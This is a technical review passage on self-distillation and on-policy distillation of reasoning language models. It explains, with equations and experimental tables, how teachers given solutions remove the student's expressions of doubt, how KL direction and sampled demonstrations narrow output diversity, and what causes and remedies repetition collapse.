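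Kim and colleagues ranked the contexts by argument, without measuring the mutual information, and their argument is incomplete. The full solution must rank highest because the other two contexts derive from it, but that does not show that the write-up ranks below the rewritten response.

### What the student can't copy

Suppose half the problems in a set need method A and half need method B, and the student can't tell which is which. Before distillation, it picks a method at random. When it picks the wrong one, it writes "Wait" and switches 60% of the time, so it solves $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 80\%$ of the problems. The teacher has seen the solution, so it always starts with the right method and never needs to switch. Its answers are all correct, but a student that imitates them learns to choose A or B equally often and carry on without checking, so it solves only 50%.

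The same result follows from the loss. Let $s$ stand for everything the student can make out about its state. For training on the teacher's answers, or with the forward KL, the best the student can do is to average the teacher's predictions over the solutions that might apply:

$$p_S(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{c \mid s}\left[p_T(a \mid s, c)\right].$$

The remaining loss is $I(a; c \mid s)$, the information the solution carries about the next token. Reverse KL gives a different compromise, but the student still can't use a solution that isn't in its prompt. If no solution leads the teacher to write "Wait", the student stops writing it too.

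The student can get around this when the training set has only a few problems, by memorising which method each one needs. Its confidence is then justified on those problems, but on new problems it is just as confident without having learned which method they need.

A better teacher would not prefer confident answers in this way. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, describe an ideal one,

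$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_S(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta > 0$ controls how strongly correctness counts. Any two correct answers keep the same relative probability as before, so a hesitant correct answer loses nothing to a confident one. Training towards this teacher moves the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning. A model with a solution in its prompt need not behave like this ideal, and in the researchers' tests on Qwen3 it did not. The self-distillation updates often pointed away from the direction that would have raised scores on held-out problems.

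In on-policy training, the teacher could in principle teach the student when to doubt its reasoning, by making "Wait" less likely when the reasoning is sound and more likely when it is faulty. In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that four reasoning models sometimes went back over a step when no error was visible. On average, the reasoning was wrong in only 24% of these cases. A teacher with the solution could therefore reasonably discourage most of these corrections.

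It may be much worse at encouraging the rest. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave Qwen3 teachers partial answers that contained a mathematical error. Adding the solution to the prompt raised the share that the teachers completed correctly by 22.5 to 26 percentage points. But when asked whether a partial answer was right so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones. The solution evidently helped them reach the right answer more than it helped them find the mistake. This test can't detect whether their next-token probabilities might still reflect errors they failed to report.

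### Does losing the doubt cause the harm?

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on two sets of 800 of its own correct answers, one written unaided and the other written with full solutions in its prompt. The table gives scores on four mathematics tests. AIME24 and AIME25 each contain 30 hard competition problems, and AMC23 comes from an easier competition.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
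|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unaided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided answers | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on correct answers does not guarantee a good student model. But the guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the student may also have learned to reason less before answering.

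In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues tested a confident style without showing the models any solutions. They told five models to reason without expressing doubt, kept 800 correct answers from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers. AIME24 scores fell in all five, from 50.0 to 30.0 for the DeepSeek model and from 80.0 to 43.3 for a related 32-billion-parameter model. The drops in the three weaker models were only two to four problems each. Training on confident answers can therefore do harm even when the model that wrote them had not seen the solution, although problems that a model solves without hesitating may also be easier than average.

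Adding doubt had the opposite effect. The researchers took wrong answers from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. The models then reached the correct answer in about 15% of cases. Retrying from the same point without the phrase also corrected some answers, but the phrase helped most near the end of an answer, where retrying without it almost never worked.

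Kim and colleagues compared two on-policy methods, SDPO and GRPO, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME24 score from 54.7 to 56.0 and its AMC23 score from 89.3 to 91.1, and its answers became slightly longer. SDPO with full solutions cut the two scores by about 40% and 15%. The scores fell less, but still fell, when the teacher was given only the final write-up. The AIME24 score fell by about 12% for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning trace switched on, and by about 46% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's in these runs, but lowering it to the same value only delayed the decline.

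The researchers also compared the student's and teacher's predictions token by token. The predictions differed most at the uncertainty words, with a KL divergence 1.9 times the average at "Wait" and up to 6.8 times at "Hmm". After SDPO, the DeepSeek student was less likely to write "Hmm", and its next-token probabilities were more concentrated overall, with average entropy falling from 0.378 to 0.248.

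One AIME24 problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. Read as numbers, the two rows must add up to 999 and the three columns must add up to 99. The student trained with SDPO correctly worked out that each column's digits sum to 9 and that the top row's digits sum to 8. It then counted ten choices for each column without applying the condition on the top row, and answered 1,000. The student trained with GRPO used both conditions, checked its result on several examples, and gave the correct answer, 45.

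Kim and colleagues tested whether suppressing the ten uncertainty words is enough to cause harm. They trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but penalised the words wherever they occurred, even in correct answers. Its answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than with SDPO. The researchers suggest the effect was smaller because the model could still express doubt in words not on the list, but SDPO may also do other damage. A control that penalised ten equally common words of another kind would make the test more convincing, since forcing a model to avoid any familiar words might hurt it.

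### When the teacher changes with the student

In many versions of self-distillation, the teacher slowly follows the student instead of staying fixed. This can create a feedback loop in which the student learns a more confident style, the teacher picks it up, and the solution in the teacher's prompt makes it more confident still. Kim and colleagues found that moving the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at each step shortened answers and lowered scores more than keeping it fixed.

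Hübotter and colleagues found that updating the teacher helped slightly when they trained on programming problems. The best score was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, 49.3% with one that moved 1% of the way towards the student at each step, and 50.6% with another slow method. A teacher kept identical to the student reached only 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. The two groups agree that fast updates are harmful. Slow updates might help on one task and hurt on another, but the groups also tested different rates.

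Asking the teacher to be less confident does not prevent the drop in performance. Kim and colleagues prompted it for a detailed solution with as much uncertainty as possible. Uncertainty words in guided answers rose from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5, and training with this prompt lowered the AIME24 score substantially.

### From one problem to 14,000

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by training Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning trace switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's.

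The trend was the opposite on AIME24 and MATH-500, which contain other problems. SDPO lowered these scores most when it had the fewest training problems. The drop shrank with more problems, but even a student trained on the full set scored below the original model. With GRPO, scores on the same tests rose as the number of problems grew.

In the experiment, broad coverage made the training problems harder to master with short, confident answers, but it made performance on other problems less bad. The paper concludes that self-distillation becomes less effective when coverage is broad and may even harm OOD performance, which is easy to misread as saying that broad coverage causes the harm.

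Uncertainty words followed the same pattern. On AIME24, SDPO removed more of them when the training set was smaller, while GRPO tended to add more as the set grew. This fits the memorisation account, in which a student that trains on only eight problems can drop all its checks without doing worse on those problems.

With a smaller set, each problem is also repeated more often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fewer problems from the effect of more repeats. Repetition probably matters more for SDPO than for GRPO. GRPO stops learning from a problem once all the attempts at it are correct, but SDPO still pushes correct attempts towards the more confident teacher, so each further pass over a mastered problem can change the student's style.

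### Why chemistry gained and mathematics lost

Kim and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in training coverage. The chemistry data has 2,400 questions but only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. The programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench v6, has 131 problems, all of which were used for both training and testing in the SDPO experiments. The mathematics training set is far larger and more varied, and its test problems come from separate competitions. On this account, expressing doubt while reasoning is mostly wasted effort on familiar tasks but helps on new problems.

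The programming result has a simpler explanation: the student learned to solve its training problems without getting better at programming in general. Hübotter and colleagues trained with half of each problem's unit tests, which check whether a program works, and then evaluated the student on the same problems with all the tests. SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. After 200 steps, SDPO had raised Qwen3-8B's score on the training problems by 18.4 points, even on unit tests not used in training. On new problems, SDPO lowered the score by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, SDPO lowered the score on new problems by 9.9 points and GRPO raised it by 2.6. On the training problems, GRPO also overtook SDPO after about 160 steps for the Qwen models.

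Chemistry is a fairer test because its training and test questions were separate, and the gain remained there. The table gives Adhinarta and colleagues' scores for Qwen3-8B after training on chemistry alone.

| Test | Before | After SDPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 |
| Biology | 30.5 | 27.1 | 31.1 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
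| Tool use | 57.9 | 30.6 | 59.1 |

The tool-use score after SDPO varied widely between runs, but training on each of the other three sciences also lowered the average on other subjects, by 7 to 13 points, while training on tool use did not. These results support the coverage account in one respect, since SDPO's gains in science did not extend beyond the training domain. They also show that science and mathematics differ less than the first results suggested, because one group had measured performance within the training domain and the other had measured it outside.

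The tasks also differ in how much reasoning they need, so coverage is probably not the whole explanation. The chemistry questions are multiple-choice, and a model can often answer them without a long derivation, so it has fewer chances to go wrong and less need to check. One of Kim and colleagues' results suggests that difficulty matters apart from coverage. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the full mathematics set with its reasoning trace switched off, SDPO raised the score on AMC23 from 67% to 73% but lowered it on the harder AIME24 from 25% to 23%. Both scores came from the same training data, which included neither test.

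Hübotter and colleagues had noticed the missing doubt before this critique was published, and regarded it as an improvement. They describe much of GRPO's hesitation as superficial. In one chemistry answer, the student trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated a calculation four times, wrote that it was going in circles and chose the wrong option after 5,549 tokens. The SDPO student chose the right option in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues' results partly support this view. When they trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning trace on, GRPO also reduced the number of uncertainty words, and the model's AIME24 score stayed about the same, so some of the doubt was evidently redundant, but SDPO removed too much of it.

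Hübotter and colleagues also tested for forgetting after training on the programming problems. The average score on four tests of knowledge, writing and instruction following fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. So SDPO does not always damage other abilities, at least not the kind these tests measure.

Narrow coverage does no harm when the student only has to solve one problem once. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO in this way, to search for a solution to a single hard programming problem. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs within 2,750 attempts, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model.

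### A teacher with a longer reasoning trace

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report gains from self-distillation in competition mathematics, where Kim and colleagues found that it hurt performance. Their method, OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), uses a fixed teacher with a worked solution in its prompt. It matched GRPO while generating far fewer tokens. They also noticed that the teacher and student differed much more on a few stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, and limited how much any one token could add to the loss, which probably protects some of the student's style.

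The teacher in OPSD also has another advantage, because Zhao and colleagues switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces a reasoning trace, for the teacher but not for the student. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's thinking mode and its access to the solution separately. The table gives the average score of Qwen3-8B students on three mathematics competitions with thinking mode off. The original model scored 19.3.

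| Teacher | Matching solution | No solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode on | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.2 |
| Thinking mode off | 19.5 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

Almost all of the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode, and students learned more from a teacher without the solution. The students were learning to reason at length in a mode meant for direct answers, and often wrote the marker that closes a reasoning trace. When they were tested with thinking mode on, every version of the teacher improved the score by only one or two points. In their own experiments, Qiu and Agarwal likewise found that OPSD gave no lasting gain when teacher and student used the same mode, and that removing the solution from a thinking teacher's prompt improved the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students by a further 15.2 and 8.6 points.

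These results agree with Kim and colleagues that a solution in the teacher's prompt can hold students back, but they complicate the explanation. An unrelated solution carries no information about the problem, yet at this model size it held students back as much as the real one. Perhaps any finished solution in the prompt encourages a more direct style. But Qwen3-1.7B students did better when the thinking teacher had either kind of solution, so model size matters too. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse whether its teacher received the full solution, only the final answer, or an unrelated problem with its solution.

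Kim and colleagues also tried OPSD on Qwen3-1.7B. The student improved at first and then steadily declined when only the teacher had thinking mode on, and it declined from the start when both did.

Other kinds of context may work better than full solutions. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that full solutions are the easiest context to obtain but the least useful, and reports better results from critiques that address the student's errors step by step. Such a critique identifies where the attempt went wrong, whereas a teacher given only a solution has to find the error itself. However, a person or model has to write a critique for each attempt.

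## How the training objective reduces the variety of answers

A student can keep all its abilities and still give nearly the same answer each time a user repeats a prompt. Distillation can cause this output narrowness if the training targets contain little variety, or if the loss leads the student to drop some answers its teacher would give.

### What each direction of KL penalises

Suppose an answer can continue with any of three tokens. The teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 0.49 each, and a mistaken one 0.02. A small student that can't reproduce these probabilities might end up narrow, with nearly all the probability on one good token, or broad, with equal probabilities for all three.

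| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Training with forward KL would favour the broad student, and training with reverse KL would slightly favour the narrow one. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. The teacher writes the second token about half the time and the narrow student almost never does, so this token adds $0.49\log(0.49/0.01) \approx 1.91$ to the narrow student's loss. Reverse KL weights the same token by the narrow student's probability of 0.01, so it barely changes the loss. The broad student has a high reverse KL because it makes the mistake 17 times as often as the teacher.

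Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also uses these terms. The direction of the KL divergence matters only while the student and teacher differ. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two losses have almost the same gradients when the student is close to its teacher.

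Reverse KL also does little to bring back an answer that the student has nearly lost. A language model computes a number $z_a$, called a logit, for each token, and converts the logits into probabilities. From the formulas that Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive, the gradients for one logit are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|p_S)}{\partial z_a} = p_S(a) - p_T(a), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T)}{\partial z_a} = p_S(a)\left[\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T)\right].$$

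For the narrow student's second token, the gradient is −0.48 under forward KL and −0.045 under reverse KL, so reverse KL raises that token about a tenth as strongly. The reverse KL gradient includes the factor $p_S(a)$, so it shrinks to zero as the student's probability approaches zero.

Scoring only the sampled token makes recovery even harder. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score on that token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities under the student. A good token that the student almost never samples therefore gains almost nothing.

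### A narrower teacher makes a narrower student

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, describe distillation as an exchange of coverage for quality. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of the data, they define

$$\text{precision} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}[\log p^*(y)], \qquad \text{recall} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}[\log p_S(y)].$$

Precision is high when the student's samples are plausible under the true distribution. Recall is high when the student gives a reasonable probability to everything the true distribution produces. The values below are all negative, and those closer to zero are better.

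Cha and Cho first simulated this with points from eight clusters, using a student that could represent only one cluster. When trained directly on the points, the student centred on the nearly empty space between the clusters, with a precision of −20.26 and a recall of −2.64. They then fitted a teacher with four clusters and sharpened it until it sampled almost entirely from its most heavily weighted cluster. A student trained on those samples produced realistic points, but all from one region, so precision rose to −0.70 and recall fell to −42.45.

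The second experiment used three sizes of the language model SmolLM2. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million texts sampled from it. They then generated 10 million texts from the teacher at each of four sampling temperatures and trained a separate 135-million-parameter student on each set. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier.

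| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher, temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Largest model, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |

Lowering the temperature caused most of the gain in precision and loss of recall. At temperature 1.0, distillation still raised precision by about 1.1 and reduced recall only slightly. All the students trained on the teacher's text, which corresponds to forward KL, so they became narrow because that text was narrow. The precision measure is also limited, because a student that repeated one very probable sentence would score well.

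### Separating KL direction from on-policy sampling

On-policy distillation usually combines answers written by the student with reverse KL, so either could reduce variety. To separate their effects, Zucchet and Linderman distilled three larger Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, testing all four combinations of answer source and KL direction. They measured the average entropy of the student's next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_a p_S(a)\log p_S(a)$, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

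Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with both kinds of sampling. On-policy sampling gave slightly higher entropy than off-policy sampling, but this effect was only a third to half as large as that of KL direction. Each combination had only one training run, though the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman also prove an exact relationship. Once training has converged, the average entropies satisfy

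$$\bar H(p_S) = \bar H(p_T) + \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S).$$

The broad student in the three-token example satisfies this, with $0.78 + 0.32 = 1.10$. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. Reverse KL doesn't guarantee this. In a small simulation, it lowered the student's entropy until the task became too hard for the student, then raised it. In the language model experiments, the student's average entropy never rose above the teacher's under reverse KL.

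Forward KL compares the student with its teacher, not with the student's own starting point. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses forward KL, with the training text in place of a teacher, so it can still reduce variety when that text varies little. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested this in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning six general models on Alpaca. They measured how much the wording of several answers to the same prompt overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a set of short prompts, the overlap rose in all six models, for example from 12.7 to 44.5 for Mistral-12B. Quality, as rated by another language model, rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5, so some of the lost variety was probably incoherence.

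Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the rest to forgetting and to the neglect of rare patterns in the training data. Their loss, TOFU, gives more weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability and discourages overconfidence. It reduced Mistral's overlap to 21.2, with a quality of 4.0. In a separate test on mathematics, it raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in several attempts from 30.9% to 38.6%, but average accuracy fell from 15.1% to 14.7%. They justify the loss by assuming a single correct token at each position, so the justification may not carry over to matching a teacher's full probabilities.

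Two other controlled comparisons both found that the choice of KL affects variety, but their results on accuracy conflict. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that reverse KL raised a small Qwen3 student's average accuracy in mathematics by 2.45 points. With training on up to 4,096 tokens per answer, reverse KL also drove entropy close to zero and gave a lower average pass@k than forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues trained a small Llama student on medicine, science and arithmetic. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% accuracy in every configuration, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%, depending largely on the learning rate. Their learning rates were at least 20 times as high as Zhao and colleagues', which may explain much of the conflict.

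On-policy sampling raised both accuracy and pass@k by about two points in Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, and it improved Piskorz and colleagues' results on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle. A developer who wants more varied answers should therefore change the loss first and keep on-policy sampling.

### Demonstrations drawn from the student's own answers

Self-distillation can also reduce the variety of answers when the solution in the teacher's prompt is one of the student's own correct answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) show mathematically in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that this can favour common correct answers over rare ones.

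Let $p_0$ be the starting model, which also serves as a fixed teacher, and let $c$ be a correct answer shown to it as a demonstration. The effect of the demonstration on another answer $y$ is

$$i(y; c \mid x) = \log\frac{p_0(y \mid x, c)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

This score, the pointwise conditional mutual information, is positive if seeing $c$ makes the teacher more likely to write $y$. Let $\bar i(y)$ be its average over the demonstrations. The student minimises

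$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta \ge 0$ sets a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Replacing $\log p_0(y \mid x,c)$ with $\log p_0(y \mid x) + i(y;c \mid x)$ turns this into

$$(1+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\left[\bar i(y)\right].$$

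Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same form, with a reward for correctness where this loss has $\bar i(y)$. To find the minimum, define

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\bar i(y)}{1+\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The loss then equals $(1+\beta)\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_S \| p^*) - \log Z\right]$. Only the KL term depends on the student, and it is smallest when $p_S = p^*$. If the starting model is $k$ times as likely to write correct answer $y_1$ as correct answer $y_2$, the best student has the ratio

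$$\frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_2 \mid x)} = k\,\exp\left(\frac{\bar i(y_1) - \bar i(y_2)}{1+\beta}\right).$$

If the starting ratio is 3 and the score difference is 0.5, the ratio rises to $3e^{0.5} \approx 4.9$ with no KL penalty, and still to about 3.9 with $\beta = 1$. Ideal reinforcement learning would leave it at 3.

Sampling alone can produce a difference of 0.5. Suppose the student solves a problem by method A three times as often as by method B, so 75% of the demonstrations use A. Suppose also that each demonstration multiplies the teacher's odds of using the demonstrated method by $e$ (about 2.7). The average change in the log-odds of A is then $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. If half the demonstrations used each method, the change would be zero and the ratio would stay at 3.

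The demonstrations therefore cover the valid answers only as well as the student already does, and they can't include a method that the student never samples. If the updated student became the teacher and supplied new demonstrations, the ratio in this example would rise from 4.9 to about 9.6 in the next round.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues simulated such a feedback loop with 100 possible actions in four equal groups, two of which earned a reward. At each step, the teacher's probabilities were the student's current ones, raised near a correct action that the student had sampled. The student always ended up choosing only from the rewarded group it had slightly favoured at the start, however strong the KL penalty. With GRPO, the student kept choosing from both rewarded groups at any KL penalty above zero.

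### Effects on graph puzzles and science questions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested language models on puzzles they built to make different solution methods easy to count. Each prompt describes a graph where several chains lead away from a start node, and each chain consists of one kind of thing, such as birds or fruits. The model has to find a path to a node with a given name, and more than one chain ends in a node with that name. In the training graphs, some valid paths had 11 nodes and others had 15, so a model could do well by learning to take only the short ones.

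They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 such graphs. On new graphs of the same kind, and on larger ones, the self-distilled student did well on its first attempt but gained little from further attempts. Its answers also used fewer kinds of chain than those of students trained with GRPO. In a harder test, all paths had 11 nodes and missing links blocked the chains to one of the two target nodes. The self-distilled student failed this test completely because its answers had become too uniform in training, and its usual kind of path was not always available.

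The researchers showed the teacher correct and varied solutions from models trained with a reward for diversity, but the students' answers still had little variety and their scores on the harder test stayed low. Reverse KL may be part of the reason. With $\beta = 0$, the best student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities under the different demonstrations. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 after one demonstration and 0.0001 after another, the geometric mean is about 0.007, whereas forward KL would lead to the ordinary average, about 0.25. Reverse KL can therefore suppress an answer that resembles only some of the demonstrations, however varied they are.

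The results on science questions were less dramatic. The table gives averages over biology, chemistry, materials science and physics.

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Averaging the losses from three teachers, each with a different demonstration, left pass@16 almost unchanged. Self-distillation had the higher pass@1 and GRPO had the higher pass@16, except in materials science, where GRPO had the higher pass@1 for Qwen (79.3 compared with 78.1) and self-distillation had the higher pass@16 for Olmo (84.1 compared with 79.6).

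Pass@16 is hard to interpret here because the questions were multiple-choice. A model that guessed at random among four options would find the right one within 16 attempts about 99% of the time. GRPO's higher scores may partly reflect varied guesses rather than varied reasoning, so the graph puzzles are better evidence that models lose methods.

Token entropy would have been a misleading measure of variety here, because on the science questions the self-distilled students had higher token entropy than those trained with GRPO but lower pass@16. A student can vary its wording and still reach the same answer every time. Zucchet and Linderman's results concern the spread of next-token probabilities, which can differ from the variety of methods a student uses.

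The theorem also simplifies what developers do by assuming reverse KL and a fixed teacher. Hübotter and colleagues' default settings instead use a measure halfway between the two directions of KL and a teacher that slowly follows the student. When Zucchet and Linderman replaced that measure with pure reverse KL in chemistry, entropy collapsed. It also collapsed when the teacher was always identical to the student. Other settings changed accuracy by only a few points as long as entropy did not collapse.

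### Collapse into repetition

In some on-policy distillation runs, the student goes beyond favouring one good answer and repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced such a case with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the untuned base version of Qwen3-1.7B as the student. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers to competition problems hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

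The student had nevertheless learned what the teacher's scores encouraged. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's answers by the average score the teacher gave their tokens. The highest-scoring answers tended to be the longest and most repetitive, and almost none were correct. With a different pair of models, for which training succeeded, the highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct.

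The way scoring works helps explain this. For a token that the student samples in state $s$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_S}\left[\log p_T(a \mid s) - \log p_S(a \mid s)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)(s) \le 0.$$

In ordinary reasoning, the two models often give the next token different probabilities, so the average score is clearly negative. Once an answer begins to loop, the next token is easy to predict, so both models give it a probability near 1 and the score is near zero. Training therefore lowers the probability of ordinary text more than that of the loop. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) gives direct evidence that teachers continue loops. When Qwen3-8B was given answers to continue in which a student had begun to repeat itself, it kept repeating the pattern in 93% of cases.

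A falling loss can therefore hide a drop in variety. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), which trains models to write software, the loss for GLM-4.5-Air fell while repetition rose sharply. The run used reverse KL and compared only the most likely tokens. The same loss improved a Qwen student, and a different loss avoided repetition in GLM. The problem extends beyond very small students. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's outputs grew longer and more repetitive, and its task performance got worse.

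*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some runaway answers to a teacher and student that use different tokens to mark the end of an answer. The teacher gives the student's end token a low probability, so the student learns not to stop. This problem needs a technical correction rather than more varied training.

Researchers have tried several remedies for the other cases. Cui and colleagues left answers that hit the length limit out of the loss, which raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already been through SFT avoided the collapse altogether and gave 16.4%, although that student was also stronger at the start. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty for moving away from a reference model with a mixture of rollouts, and reports an average improvement of 7.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that mixing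 the two KL directions prevented the collapse in long runs with little or no loss of accuracy, but only when forward KL had most of the weight. They also tried starting with short answers and lengthening them only while entropy stayed above a threshold. This raised accuracy by 3.6 points compared with training on long answers throughout, and made answers about a third as long.

Even successful runs can make a student more reliable without letting it solve new problems. In Cui and colleagues' successful case, accuracy on three years of a hard mathematics competition rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. The untrained student had solved 73 problems at least once in several hundred attempts. The trained student solved 65 of those and no others, and a student with a different teacher solved 63. The comparison favours the untrained student on problems that only a trained student had solved in 256 attempts,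 because the untrained student got up to 1,024 attempts at them. Still, the trained students mostly got better at finding answers that the untrained student could already find.

### Reweighting the updates that remove variety

Adding forward KL everywhere requires the teacher's probabilities for many tokens, which takes a lot of computation for long answers. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reduces this computation by adding forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, which is where a student is most likely to lose alternatives. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites a case in which 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had high entropy but only 6.8% of the student's did.

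Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, developed a cheaper method that uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. They first worked out how a single update changes the student's entropy. Let $A_y$ be the score of the token $y$ that the student wrote. For a small step of size $\eta$ on the logits, the change in entropy is

$$\Delta H \approx \eta A_y D_y, \qquad D_y = \sum_a p_S(a)^2\big(\log p_S(a) + H\big) - p_S(y)\big(\log p_S(y) + H\big).$$

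Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then $D_y$ is about −0.04 for the likely token and 0.36 for the unlikely one. A positive score on the likely token lowers entropy, while the same score on the unlikely token raises it. A developer therefore can't tell from the score alone which updates reduce variety.

When Yang and colleagues measured where entropy was lost during training, most of the loss came from tokens on which the two models nearly agreed. Each such update has a tiny effect and teaches the student little, but there are a great many of them. The new method leaves updates that raise entropy unchanged. If an update would lower entropy, the method multiplies its score by

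$$w_y = \frac{|p_T(y \mid s) - p_S(y \mid s)|}{p_T(y \mid s) + p_S(y \mid s)}.$$

When the student's probability is 0.5 and the teacher's is 0.55, $w_y$ is about 0.05, so the update almost disappears. If the teacher's probability is 0.05 instead, $w_y$ is 0.82 and most of the update remains.

The method was tested on students whose teachers were versions of the same model trained further with GRPO. The table gives pass@16 for Qwen3-4B on four sets of competition problems.

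| Test | Before | Teacher | Plain on-policy | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 65.7 | 70.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 39.0 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 60.1 |

Pass@1 rose by one or two points on three of the tests and fell by 0.2 on the fourth. Qwen3-8B's pass@16 scores rose similarly, by 2.5 to 7.2 points, but the gains on two programming tests were only about one point. Removing all entropy-lowering updates, instead of shrinking them, cut pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 56.7 to 52.1, so many of those updates contain useful corrections.

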